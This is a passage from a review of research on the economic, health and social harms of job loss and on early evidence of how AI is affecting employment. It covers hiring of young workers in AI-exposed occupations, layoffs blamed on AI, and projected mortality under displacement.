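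Jahoda later turned such observations into a theory. The intended purpose of a job is to earn a living, but she argued that it also has five unintended benefits: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in a common purpose. She argued that unemployment causes distress mainly because people lose these benefits. The psychologist David Fryer disagreed, arguing that most of the distress comes from lack of money, which leaves people unable to plan their lives or act on their plans.

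*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) concludes that both accounts are partly right. This review of research on people without jobs, written by staff of the AI company Google DeepMind, cites an Australian study that tested both accounts on the same unemployed people. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of poor wellbeing. Status, daily structure and common purpose were also linked to wellbeing, but social contact and regular activity were not. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether low status made them unhappy or being unhappy made them feel they had low status.

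*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated the effect of pay from that of everything else a job provides. The researchers randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. For eight weeks, one group did paid survey work for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Another received the same money without the work, and a control group received only a small fee. One index combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar outcomes. Work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Those given work were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. After the eight weeks, 69 percent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

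The job seems to have helped mainly by making people feel more valuable to their families. There was little evidence that having company or a sense of serving the community mattered, and the workers did not spend the rest of their day differently. These results fit lost status better than idle time as an explanation of the harm. But the refugees could not legally work and had little else to do, and the experiment gave jobs to people without work rather than taking jobs away. Hussam and her co-authors warn against applying the result to other settings.

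### Retiring from unemployment

Retirement in Germany offers a test of whether lost status matters in a richer country. When an unemployed man retires, his free time stays the same and his income often changes little, but people no longer expect him to work. If lost status is part of the harm of unemployment, he should become happier as soon as he retires.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) followed 696 long-term unemployed Germans and about 2,100 employed ones into retirement, using an annual survey that asks people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

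| | Year before retirement | First year of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, previously employed | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Life satisfaction, previously unemployed | 6.12 | 6.47 |
| Monthly household income per person (adjusted for household size), previously unemployed | €1,208 | €1,283 |

*Incomes are in 2006 prices.*

Retirement closed about a third of the gap in satisfaction between unemployed and employed people. After adjusting for changes in income, health and family circumstances, unemployed men gained 0.41 points more than employed men when they retired. Among women who had not been unemployed before, the extra gain was close to zero, which fits the idea that people expect men in particular to have a job.

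*How retiring makes unemployed happier*, the researchers' own summary on VoxEU, goes further and attributes most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment to lost identity. That is harder to support, because retirement also replaces a benefit that may be conditional with a pension for life, so some of the gain could be relief about money even though the amount barely changed. The study also measured satisfaction, which is very different from deaths or crime.

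Chan and colleagues compare the German result with research on retirees and lottery winners. About 70 percent of retirees in one study kept the same level of wellbeing when they stopped working, but the 20 to 30 percent who feel they were forced to retire tend to fare more like the unemployed. Among lottery winners in Sweden and the United States, 85 to 89 percent went on working, even though the average prize in one American study was $7.2 million. Chan and colleagues conclude that wellbeing depends more on having a choice about working than on having a job.

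The lottery evidence is weaker than it looks because, although it shows that most people with jobs want to keep them, it doesn't show how losing those jobs would affect the winners. People who feel forced to retire are also often ill, which could explain why they differ from other retirees, but the difference remained after researchers adjusted for health and income.

If lost status is part of the harm, losing a job should hurt less where many others have lost theirs. A British study in the review found that it hurt mental wellbeing less when a person's partner, other adults in the household or people of the same sex in the region were also out of work. But deaths after the Danish closures rose much more where unemployment was high, so less stigma evidently did not protect those men.

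### Which harms money could prevent

Money seems more likely to prevent property crime than other harms. Britto and his co-authors cite Rose's finding that a 10 percent increase in unemployment benefits reduced reoffending among Americans with criminal records by 5.4 percent over the three quarters after a job loss. They also cite a study finding that Alaska's universal payments to residents reduced property crime by 10 percent but increased substance-abuse incidents by 8 percent. Extra money may therefore do little to reduce drinking and drug offences. Bennett and Ouazad also found that unemployment benefits in Denmark had no effect on crime when they came without requirements to train or look for work.

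Money could also prevent some of the harm to health, especially in poor families. Cellini, Menezes and Foureaux Koppensteiner (2024) found that single mothers in Brazil who lost their jobs during pregnancy had lighter babies, and that unemployment insurance reduced the harm, particularly for low earners. In the United States, higher benefits seemed to limit the rise in suicides after layoffs. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Savings protected the Americans from depression but made no difference in Europe. Attitudes to work also differ between America and Europe, so safety nets may not explain the whole gap.

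Benefits would probably not prevent most of the deaths soon after a layoff. Amorim and colleagues found that unemployment insurance only partly reduced the damage to Brazilian men's health, and that lost income explained only part of it. Lost income also seems to explain only a small part of the rise in deaths after the Danish closures. The men's earnings fell by 13 percent in the first year. If earnings affected death rates as they did in Pennsylvania, that would raise the men's death rate by about 7 percent, but it rose by 36 percent over four years.

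Money also looks like a poor remedy for the harm to couples. Lost earnings explained little of the rise in divorce in Norway or the rise in deaths among displaced men's partners in Finland. In Brazil, domestic violence rose after benefits ran out. Payments could still help families that a job loss pushes into poverty, which was rare in the Nordic studies.

Chan and her co-authors conclude that purely financial measures such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be valuable but far from sufficient. The evidence on deaths, marriages and life satisfaction supports this conclusion, but their review left out studies of basic income. A universal payment might also carry less stigma than unemployment benefit, and none of the studies of displaced workers can test that.

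## Whose jobs is AI affecting so far?

The clearest sign of AI's effect on American employment is that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs such as software development and customer service, where AI can do many of the tasks. Experienced workers in those occupations have mostly kept their jobs. More Americans are losing jobs than a few years ago, but there is little evidence that AI accounts for much of the increase.

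### The 2026 displacement survey

The government's latest survey of displaced workers, published in August 2026, counted 7.4 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025, up from 6.3 million between 2021 and 2023. Both periods include 2023, so the rise reflects the difference between 2024–25 and 2021–22, when many employers were short of staff.

The number of displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years rose by 746,000 to 3.3 million. Manufacturing accounted for 215,000 of the increase, although AI has so far mainly affected office work.

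The share of these long-serving workers who had a job again by January 2026 fell steeply with age, from 73 percent at ages 25 to 54 to 39 percent at 65 and over. These rates had hardly changed since the previous survey, in January 2024. Many of the older workers without jobs had retired or stopped looking, but the share of displaced men aged 55 to 64 who had left the labour force fell by 17 percentage points to 19.6 percent.

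According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 49 percent of workers who lost a full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. The drop may partly reflect a return to normal, because unusually fast wage growth in 2021–23 probably made it easier to match an old salary.

The survey can't show how many of these people lost their jobs to AI, because none of the reasons it records refers to technology. If an employer replaced someone with software, the survey would record that their position was abolished, as it would for someone who lost a job in an ordinary reorganisation.

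### Slower returns to work from exposed jobs

Economists at Goldman Sachs used the same survey to study people who lost jobs in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning that current AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks. Their sample included more than 15,000 workers displaced between 2016 and 2025. Compared with other displaced workers, those who had lost exposed jobs since the start of 2025 took about a month longer to find work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

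The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and about three weeks for younger people, who also held fewer temporary jobs in the meantime. Older workers have less time to make up lost earnings before they retire, so a slow return to work can cost them more.

Pierfrancesco Mei, the Goldman economist who did the analysis, thinks these delays are about as long as those after earlier waves of technological change. In Goldman's data going back to 1979, workers displaced by technology had slower earnings growth than other displaced workers and were more likely to become unemployed again. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest. Goldman says it is too early to tell whether education and location will matter the same way this time.

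The Goldman analysis measures whether displaced workers' jobs were exposed to AI, not whether AI caused the layoffs. It counts a software developer whose employer ran out of money as displaced from an exposed job, even if AI had nothing to do with the layoff. Exposed workers might also be slow to find new jobs because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped recruiting.

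The estimate for a year after the job loss is especially uncertain. The survey took place in January 2026, so only people who lost their jobs at the very start of 2025 had been out of work for a full year. The estimate must be based on few people or on a projection from shorter spells out of work.

### Young workers whom employers don't hire

Displacement surveys cover only people who had a job to lose, but *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to look at hiring as well. The records come from ADP, a payroll-processing company, and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 of how far language models could take over each task.

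Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

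Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If employers had been replacing their young staff with AI, one would expect more departures from exposed jobs. Many of the people affected were not hired in the first place, so counts of displaced workers leave them out. Earlier research still suggests that young people shut out of work may commit more crime for years.

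The table compares employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. The sample is slightly different and consists of firms with records going back to 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree.

| Age | Gap in employment growth | Gap after adjusting for education |
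|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |
| 31–34 | −1.4 points | −1.5 points |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points | +1.3 points |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points | −2.9 points |

Only the gaps for the youngest group are larger than chance would likely produce, and the adjusted gap only barely is. This is consistent with Goldman's finding that older workers fare worse. Experienced workers in exposed occupations don't seem to be losing their jobs unusually often, but those who do take longer to find another.

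The effect of the education adjustment is hard to interpret. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who might be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, the true effect is about half the headline figure or less. But AI may be replacing young graduates because it is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, and then the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes a general slump in graduate hiring a less convincing explanation.

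Critics have suggested other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work and a job market with little hiring or firing. Interest rates seem a weak explanation, since the gap kept widening long after they peaked and adjusting for them barely changed it. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

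A general hiring freeze is harder to rule out as an explanation. It hurts new workers most, and many people enter exposed occupations after college, at 22 or later. The researchers reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations by more than a general freeze would explain.

The type of AI use seems to matter too. Using data from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its model Claude, the researchers found that young workers' employment fell where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI. Employment did not show the same decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work, though this second result was less consistent in later data.

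There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already followed different paths during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's (2026) summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the exact method. It describes the findings as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap. AI has likely had some effect on young workers, but the 19 percent estimate is probably too high.

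### When employers blame AI

Employers sometimes give AI as the reason for a layoff. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give.

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts that employers blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
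| November | 20,992 | 28% |

CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists 142,393 announced job cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, and 214,218 since 2023. Goldman's own count had reached 208,000 by October.

Employers blamed AI for about 72,000 job cuts from 2023 to 2025 (the total minus this year's cuts). That is about 1 percent of the 7.4 million people displaced in those years, and about 6 percent of the increase since the previous survey. The two sources measure different things, but the gap is so large that these cuts cannot explain much of the rise in displacement.

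These statements are weak evidence of what AI has done, and they can err in both directions. An employer may blame AI for a layoff that has a less flattering cause. *AI & Jobs*, by the American advocacy group TechEquity, argues that companies have blamed AI for cuts they made to correct pandemic overhiring or to impress investors. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, even if it can't yet do the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that collects the figures, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing particular jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles."

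The monthly totals also vary too much to track a technology that is spreading steadily. They depend on a few large announcements, which can describe plans for years ahead. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply workforce by 2030, and some of those jobs may disappear as people retire or leave.

But the count misses employers who stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, as Lichtenberg points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). AI seems to be affecting young workers in this way, so a low count of AI layoffs is little evidence of how they are faring. The November announcements do suggest that the practice of citing AI is spreading beyond technology companies. Consumer goods makers and insurers also cited it, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

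### Low unemployment, slow hiring

The overall job market shows no sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. The Stanford researchers found that total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample. Growth has slowed. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations was only 0.1 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed ones.

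Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimated in April that AI had reduced job growth by only about 16,000 a month over the past year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. These are net figures, which include the jobs AI adds where it makes workers more productive and their services cheaper. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 above trend since 2022, but that work ends when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers are likely to take it.

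Of the 28 studies TechEquity reviewed, 13 reported or predicted significant displacement, 13 found the effect unclear and 2 predicted that new jobs would make up for the losses. TechEquity chose studies that news articles often cite, so the tally doesn't represent research as a whole. Its more useful objection is that exposure scores show what AI could do, often as judged by an AI model, and an employer may still decide that replacing the worker is too costly or impractical. This criticism applies less to the Stanford study, which compares exposure with actual employment.

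The unemployment rate makes the job market look healthier than it is. It doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell by 0.1 points in November because about 178,000 people left the labour force, while employers cut 6,000 jobs. *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (Gould, 2026) notes that low unemployment has coincided with weak hiring and a steady rise in the number of people out of work for more than a year. Displaced workers usually do worst when they spend a long time without a job, so slow hiring could make each layoff more harmful even if layoffs stay rare.

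The Miami Herald reports that unemployment among Generation Z, the youngest adults, was 8.3 percent in June 2026, about twice the overall rate. Young people usually have much higher unemployment than older workers, so this figure alone is not evidence of an effect from AI.

Employers announced 41 percent fewer job cuts from January to November 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but more than half of the drop came from government, which had made unusually large cuts in 2025. Announced cuts in technology rose by 16 percent, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

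The small effect so far may also reflect timing. Only a quarter of American workplaces were using AI by late 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, the low number of AI layoffs at 4 percent unemployment is a poor guide to the number in the next recession.

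## How far do the findings carry over to broad displacement by AI?

Displaced worker studies measure how much worse laid-off workers fare than similar people who kept their jobs. This works when a layoff affects a few hundred people, because a layoff that small hardly changes life for the comparison group. If AI displaced workers in many occupations at once, wages, demand, taxes and attitudes to unemployment could change for everyone, and the method would miss any change that both groups shared.

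If AI took over much of the work in accounting, law and marketing, the displaced workers would apply for other jobs, and the extra competition could push down everyone's pay.

| Average yearly earnings (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | $50,000 | $35,000 | −$15,000 |
| Workers who kept their jobs | $50,000 | $45,000 | −$5,000 |

If AI cut displaced workers' pay by $15,000 and everyone else's by $5,000, a difference-in-differences estimate would be $10,000. It would understate the displaced workers' loss and leave out everyone else's. If AI instead raised the pay of everyone who kept a job, the estimate would be larger than the actual fall in displaced workers' pay. Estimates of the effect on deaths can be wrong for the same reason. If falling tax revenue closed clinics that both groups used, both death rates would rise and the gap between them might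 not change.

A small version of this problem already affects the earnings research. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) reports that estimated losses shrink when displaced workers are compared with colleagues who stayed at the same firm, because the colleagues' pay suffers too. The paper says it is unclear whether to subtract the colleagues' losses or count them as part of the harm. It also cites polls in which fear of losing a job rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, a harm that extends to people who kept their jobs.

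### The number of people displaced at once

Losing a job costs much more when many other people are out of work. Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records to follow American men aged 50 or under who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. They added up each group's losses over 20 years:

total loss = Σₛ₌₁¹⁰ δₛ / (1 + r)ˢ⁻¹ + Σₛ₌₁₁²⁰ δ₁₀(1 − λ)ˢ⁻¹⁰ / (1 + r)ˢ⁻¹

Here δₛ is the average earnings loss in year s, and r is a 5 percent interest rate that makes distant losses count for less. They assumed that losses fade at a constant rate λ after year 10, because they could not follow the later groups for the full 20 years.

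| National unemployment in the year of the layoff | Loss, in years of earlier pay | Loss, as a share of expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.1 | 10% |
| 5–5.9% | 1.6 | 11% |
| 6–6.9% | 1.6 | 11% |
| 7–7.9% | 2.1 | 14% |
| 8% or more | 2.8 | 20% |

If AI displaced enough people to push unemployment from its current 4 percent to above 8 percent, the loss per displaced worker could more than double. That figure is less certain than the general pattern because the bottom row covers only about two years in the early 1980s.

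Not every estimate of social harm needs to be scaled up, because some of the studies already cover periods of broad displacement. Of the American men under 50 who held long-term jobs at larger firms in 1979, 16 percent lost a job in a mass layoff over the next six years. In the Finnish study by Zellers and colleagues, 19 percent of workers with secure private-sector jobs were displaced in five years. The death rates from Pennsylvania and Finland therefore reflect what happens to displaced workers in a deep slump. Davis and von Wachter called the Pennsylvania mortality result "a very bad case scenario" for most times and places, but thought it might fit people who lost jobs after 2008.

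### Large layoffs and small ones

Most research on displaced workers uses mass layoffs, but Cederlöf calculates that these accounted for only about 8 percent of involuntary job losses in the United States between 2003 and 2012. To study smaller layoffs, he used a Swedish law that requires employers to dismiss the most recently hired first among workers doing similar tasks. When two colleagues were hired a few months apart, one can lose the job while the other keeps it. Comparing them shows the effect of losing the job, with little risk that the employer picked the weaker worker.

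In the first year, displaced workers earned 42 percent less than colleagues who kept their jobs. On average the gap closed after about seven years, but recovery differed greatly between small and large layoffs. When Cederlöf compared displaced workers with similar people at stable firms, those from small layoffs had recovered after seven years, but those from layoffs of at least 19 percent of the workplace still earned about 50,000 kronor (roughly $5,000) a year less.

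The difference remained after Cederlöf adjusted for the workers' characteristics, their industry and the year. The long-run estimates are imprecise, and the gap between small and large layoffs is only borderline statistically significant. But the losses grew steadily with the size of the layoff, and the gap between the smallest 25% of layoffs and the largest 25% is unlikely to be due to chance. Workers from large layoffs spent more time unemployed and more often left the labour force. Cederlöf suggests that colleagues who lose their jobs together have similar skills and contacts, so they compete for the same vacancies.

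How well the findings apply to AI depends on how employers cut jobs. If each firm dismisses a few people in good times, the studies probably overstate the lasting harm. But if thousands of firms each dismiss a few customer service workers in the same year, those workers will compete with one another for jobs, as colleagues from a closed plant do. Cederlöf measured the size of a layoff relative to the workplace, so his results can't show whether many small layoffs in one occupation do as much damage as one large layoff. He also warns that researchers need to check whether the findings on health, mortality and crime after mass layoffs hold for smaller ones.

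### Office workers in cities

The jobs most exposed to AI are mainly office jobs, whereas many of the Pennsylvania men worked in steel. This difference probably lowers the harm to neighbours, since local death rates have tended to rise after factory job losses and fall after other job losses. It probably matters less for the displaced workers themselves, since deaths in Pennsylvania also rose among those who had not worked in factories.

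Office workers may still have a lot to lose. *Employment trajectories for redundancies caused by major workplace closures and/or layoffs*, a report by the Swedish government agency Tillväxtanalys, concludes that high earners fared worst, although the cost of moving to new work over five years was minimal even during the financial crisis. That minimal cost is hard to reconcile with the permanent losses that Cederlöf found after large layoffs and the 11 percent loss after five years that Bertheau and colleagues found in Sweden.

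A city offers more other jobs than a town with one large employer, which should also reduce the harm. But the advantage depends on other employers still hiring, as the Danish closures showed. If AI reduces demand for the same occupations in every city, a laid-off worker can't escape the problem by moving.

### Women as well as men

Including women lowers the expected number of deaths per displaced worker, given the results from Brazil and from the Finnish couples in *In sickness and in health*. Applying the Pennsylvania figure for men to a mixed group of office workers therefore probably overestimates their deaths.

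Job loss also harms women financially. Davis and von Wachter found that women lost an average of 1.5 years of pre-layoff pay after a mass layoff, compared with 1.7 for men. In recessions, women lost 3.3 years' pay and men lost 2.5, though only about an eighth of the years studied were recession years.

The finding of no extra deaths among displaced women might not carry over to broad displacement either. Most of the Finnish women probably had a partner who earned more than they did and kept his job. If AI displaces both partners, neither can rely on the other's pay, and studies that follow one job loss at a time don't show what happens then.

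### Occupations that disappear

After most layoffs, some workers find a similar job at another firm. If the whole occupation has gone, workers have to start again in a field where their experience counts for less, which raises the expected harm.

Hanushek and colleagues found that the German workers who lost little after a closure had quickly changed industry, occupation and especially region. Similar workers with catastrophic losses eventually made about as many changes, but more slowly. Changing occupation is therefore not disastrous in itself, as long as another field is hiring.

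Employers may also raise hiring standards just when people need to switch occupations. Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, models a job market in which employers in skilled occupations demand more of applicants during a recession, and he cites studies of job advertisements that support this. A displaced accountant might then have to take less skilled work, even if skilled jobs still exist in other fields. Standards can fall again after a recession, but an occupation that AI has taken over may never recover.

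### Less shame

One reason job loss could hurt less if it became common is that employers may stop treating a layoff as a bad sign about the worker. When a firm dismisses one person in twenty, a new employer may suspect that it kept the better ones, but that suspicion makes little sense when the firm dismisses half its staff. Cederlöf mentions this as a reason why people from large layoffs might do better than people from small ones. They did worse, so any benefit was smaller than the harm from having many competitors for the same jobs.

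People may also feel less ashamed of losing a job when many others lose theirs too, which would fit the British finding that unemployment hurts wellbeing less where it is common. But the Danish closures give no reason to expect fewer deaths, so less shame would probably reduce the harm only a little, mainly the harm to mood and perhaps to marriages.

### Money for income support

Benefits seem to prevent some of the crime and hardship that follow job loss, but paying for them is harder when more people need them. Suppose a government pays every displaced worker half the average wage and raises the money from people who still have jobs. Those people must pay 2.6 percent of their wages if 5 percent of workers are displaced, and 12.5 percent if 20 percent are displaced.

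Unlike a recession, AI could raise total output while reducing wages, which would leave plenty of company profit to tax. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) quotes a similar point about trade from the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who argued in 1939 that a government could tax those who gained from lower tariffs, compensate those who lost, and leave nobody worse off.

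The American attempt to help workers displaced by imports went badly. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which could pay workers up to 75 percent of their old wage for a year if they showed that imports had caused their job loss. For more than six years, officials rejected all 26 applications. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration tightened them, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the following two years. The programme lapsed in 2022.

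Proving why workers lost their jobs would be even harder for a similar AI programme, since employers' statements about AI layoffs are unreliable. General unemployment benefits avoid this problem. Help with finding work may matter as well. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*, a summary from the Finnish research institute VATT, bases its conclusion on a comparison of seven European countries, though seven countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

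Income support could therefore increase or reduce the harm. The money might be available, but the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance suggests that much of it would arrive late or not at all.

### Fewer hires in place of layoffs

If employers use AI to avoid hiring, fewer middle-aged workers will lose their jobs than the total fall in employment suggests. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a job market with 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. When AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. Layoffs accounted for 7.2 of the 12.2 lost jobs, and reduced hiring accounted for the other 5.0. When AI cost as much as a human, firms dismissed nobody, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points because AI filled so many of the openings.

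In Fofanah's simulation, cheaper AI does less damage because low costs lead firms to expand, and people fill some of the new positions. The result depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Unemployment rose by 7.2 points when demand responded weakly to price, and hardly at all when it responded strongly. Fofanah chose the settings for illustration and held wages fixed, so the figures are not a forecast.

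For a given number of lost jobs, reduced hiring should cause fewer deaths than layoffs but possibly more crime, because it mainly affects young people.

### An illustrative projection

Suppose that AI displaces one million Americans, spread evenly between the ages of 40 and 54. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026) report in *Mortality in the United States* that 204 of every 100,000 people aged 35 to 44 died in 2025, and 381 of every 100,000 aged 45 to 54. A third of the displaced group is aged 40 to 44, so its average death rate is (204 + 2 × 381) / 3, or about 322 per 100,000. About 3,200 of the million would die in the first year even if none of them lost their jobs.

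The number of deaths per year rises as they age. Over 20 years, each person spends on average 1 year at the death rate for ages 35 to 44, 7 at the rate for 45 to 54, 9 at the rate for 55 to 64 and 3 at the rate for 65 to 74. Allowing for the group shrinking as people die, about 144,000 of the million would die within 20 years at 2025 rates.

The high case uses the average 17 percent rise in mortality from Sullivan and von Wachter's Pennsylvania study. An earlier version, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, gives 15 to 20 percent for the first 20 years. The middle case uses the 12 percent rise that Zellers and colleagues found in Finland between 1990 and 2010. The low case assumes no effect.

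| Case | Rise in the yearly death rate | Extra deaths over 20 years | Extra deaths per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (Pennsylvania) | 17% | 22,000 | 2.2 |
| Middle (Finland) | 12% | 16,000 | 1.6 |
| No effect | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The high case is close to the 12 extra deaths a year per 10,000 men that Sullivan and von Wachter estimated directly. But assuming a constant 17 percent increase in the death rate spreads the deaths too evenly over time. If the rate rose by 50 to 100 percent just after the layoffs, as it did in Pennsylvania, there would be 1,600 to 3,200 extra deaths in the first year.

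The argument for no effect is Zhang and Leung's objection that displaced workers may have been less healthy before the layoff. This objection is much weaker for the first few years than for the long run, so zero is best treated as a lower limit on the effect.

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Extra deaths over 20 years |
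|---|---|
| Everyone is 40 | 10,000 |
| Everyone is 54 | 23,000 |
| Job loss harms only the men, who are half the group | 9,000 |
| Deaths rise 36% for four years, as in Denmark, then return to normal | 5,000 |
| People in steady jobs normally die at three-quarters of the general rate | 12,000 |
| Add the deaths of displaced men's partners, as in Finland | 18,000 |

Among the assumptions about the displaced workers, the size of the rise in their death rate matters most: the result ranges from 0 to 22,000 depending on its value. How long the rise lasts and how old the workers are matter next most.

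Deaths in the rest of the population could matter far more. In the Great Recession, an area's mortality rose by 1.4 percent for each percentage point of employment lost in factories and fell by 1.1 percent for each point lost in other industries. The United States has about 280 million people aged 16 and over, so a million fewer people in work would lower the employment rate by 0.36 points. With 3.1 million deaths a year in the country, the factory rate implies about 15,000 extra deaths a year, and the rate for other industries implies about 12,000 fewer. The middle case averages only 800 extra deaths a year.

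We can't safely assume that either pattern would hold for AI, which might not reduce output and pollution as a recession does. Both also apply only while employment stays a million lower. Still, the calculation shows that we can't predict from studies of displaced workers alone even whether total deaths would rise or fall.

### The case for expecting worse

Displaced workers recover when someone else is hiring. AI could prevent this by reducing demand for many kinds of work everywhere at once. It could also keep improving, so that a bookkeeper who retrains for another office job loses that one too. Recessions end, but a fall in demand caused by AI might not, and none of these studies follows workers through a permanent fall in demand for their skills.

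The estimates also leave out harm to people who keep their jobs, such as lower wages, cuts in public services and fear of losing their own jobs. Zhang and Leung's early results from four American states suggest that mass layoffs now reduce employment by more than they used to. If public support again takes years to reach people, it will come after most of the harm that money could have prevented.

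This argument's weak point is its assumption that demand for labour falls almost everywhere. Unemployment is low, and employers have so far cut hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI without dismissing many experienced workers.

### The case for expecting better

The studies concentrate on the most harmful kind of job loss, following long-serving workers through mass layoffs, often in deep recessions. Most people lose jobs in smaller cuts, and Swedish workers recovered fully from those. Many of the workers AI displaces would be women, who seem less likely than men to die after losing a job, and many displaced workers would live in cities with other employers. Companies could also do much of their downsizing by not replacing people who leave, which would spare most middle-aged workers a layoff.

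The wider economy could also reduce the harm. Unlike a recession, AI could make a country richer, and cheaper services could lead customers to buy more and firms to hire more. A government with growing revenue could pay generous benefits without raising taxes on workers. Even the Great Recession, which put millions out of work with no such gain in output, lowered the death rate.

This argument depends on the gains reaching the people who lose their jobs. Even then, money would not prevent all the harm, because lost pay explains little of the early rise in deaths or the strain on marriages. But if displacement is gradual and other employers keep hiring, the middle case is more likely to be too high than too low.

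## Which harms are likely among older workers?

Older workers who lose their jobs are more likely than younger ones to leave work for good, and more of them die in the following years, but they rarely turn to crime. Their risks depend on how close they are to retirement. A worker who loses a job at 50 may need to earn for another 15 years, while one who loses a job at 62 may be able to draw a pension.

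### Deaths by age in Pennsylvania

Sullivan and von Wachter added men born in the 1920s to their Pennsylvania sample to see how age changes the effect of job loss on mortality. Some of these men were in their sixties at the time of the layoffs. The effect could vary with a man's current age, the time since his layoff and whether he was 60 or over when it happened. Adding up the coefficients gives the following increases in the yearly chance of dying for men from manufacturing firms.

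| Age at job loss | First year | Years 2–3 | Years 6–10 | Year 16 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200% | 121% | 36% | 14% |
| 50 | 134% | 73% | 18% | 14% |
| 57 | 104% | 51% | 18% | 14% |
| 62 | 86% | 38% | 8% | 4% |

The percentage increase was clearly larger for men aged 45 or under than for men aged 56 to 64. Men aged 46 to 55 also had a larger increase than men aged 56 to 64, but the difference was smaller and only borderline significant.

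The long-run effect on mortality was close to zero only for men who lost their jobs after 60. These men still seem to have faced a much higher risk of death in the first few years, although that estimate is uncertain. The model assumes the initial spike fades at the same speed at every age, so the early figures for a man of 62 partly reflect what happened to younger men. When Sullivan and von Wachter dropped this assumption, they found similar patterns, but the estimates became imprecise.

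The researchers suggest that Social Security, company pensions and Medicare protected the older men. Federal disability insurance also becomes much easier to get at 55, when applicants can argue that their skills no longer qualify them for other work. This is plausible, but the researchers had no data on pensions or insurance to test it. Disability insurance can't explain why the long-run effect changes at 60, because men displaced at 57 could claim it too and still had a lasting 14 percent increase.

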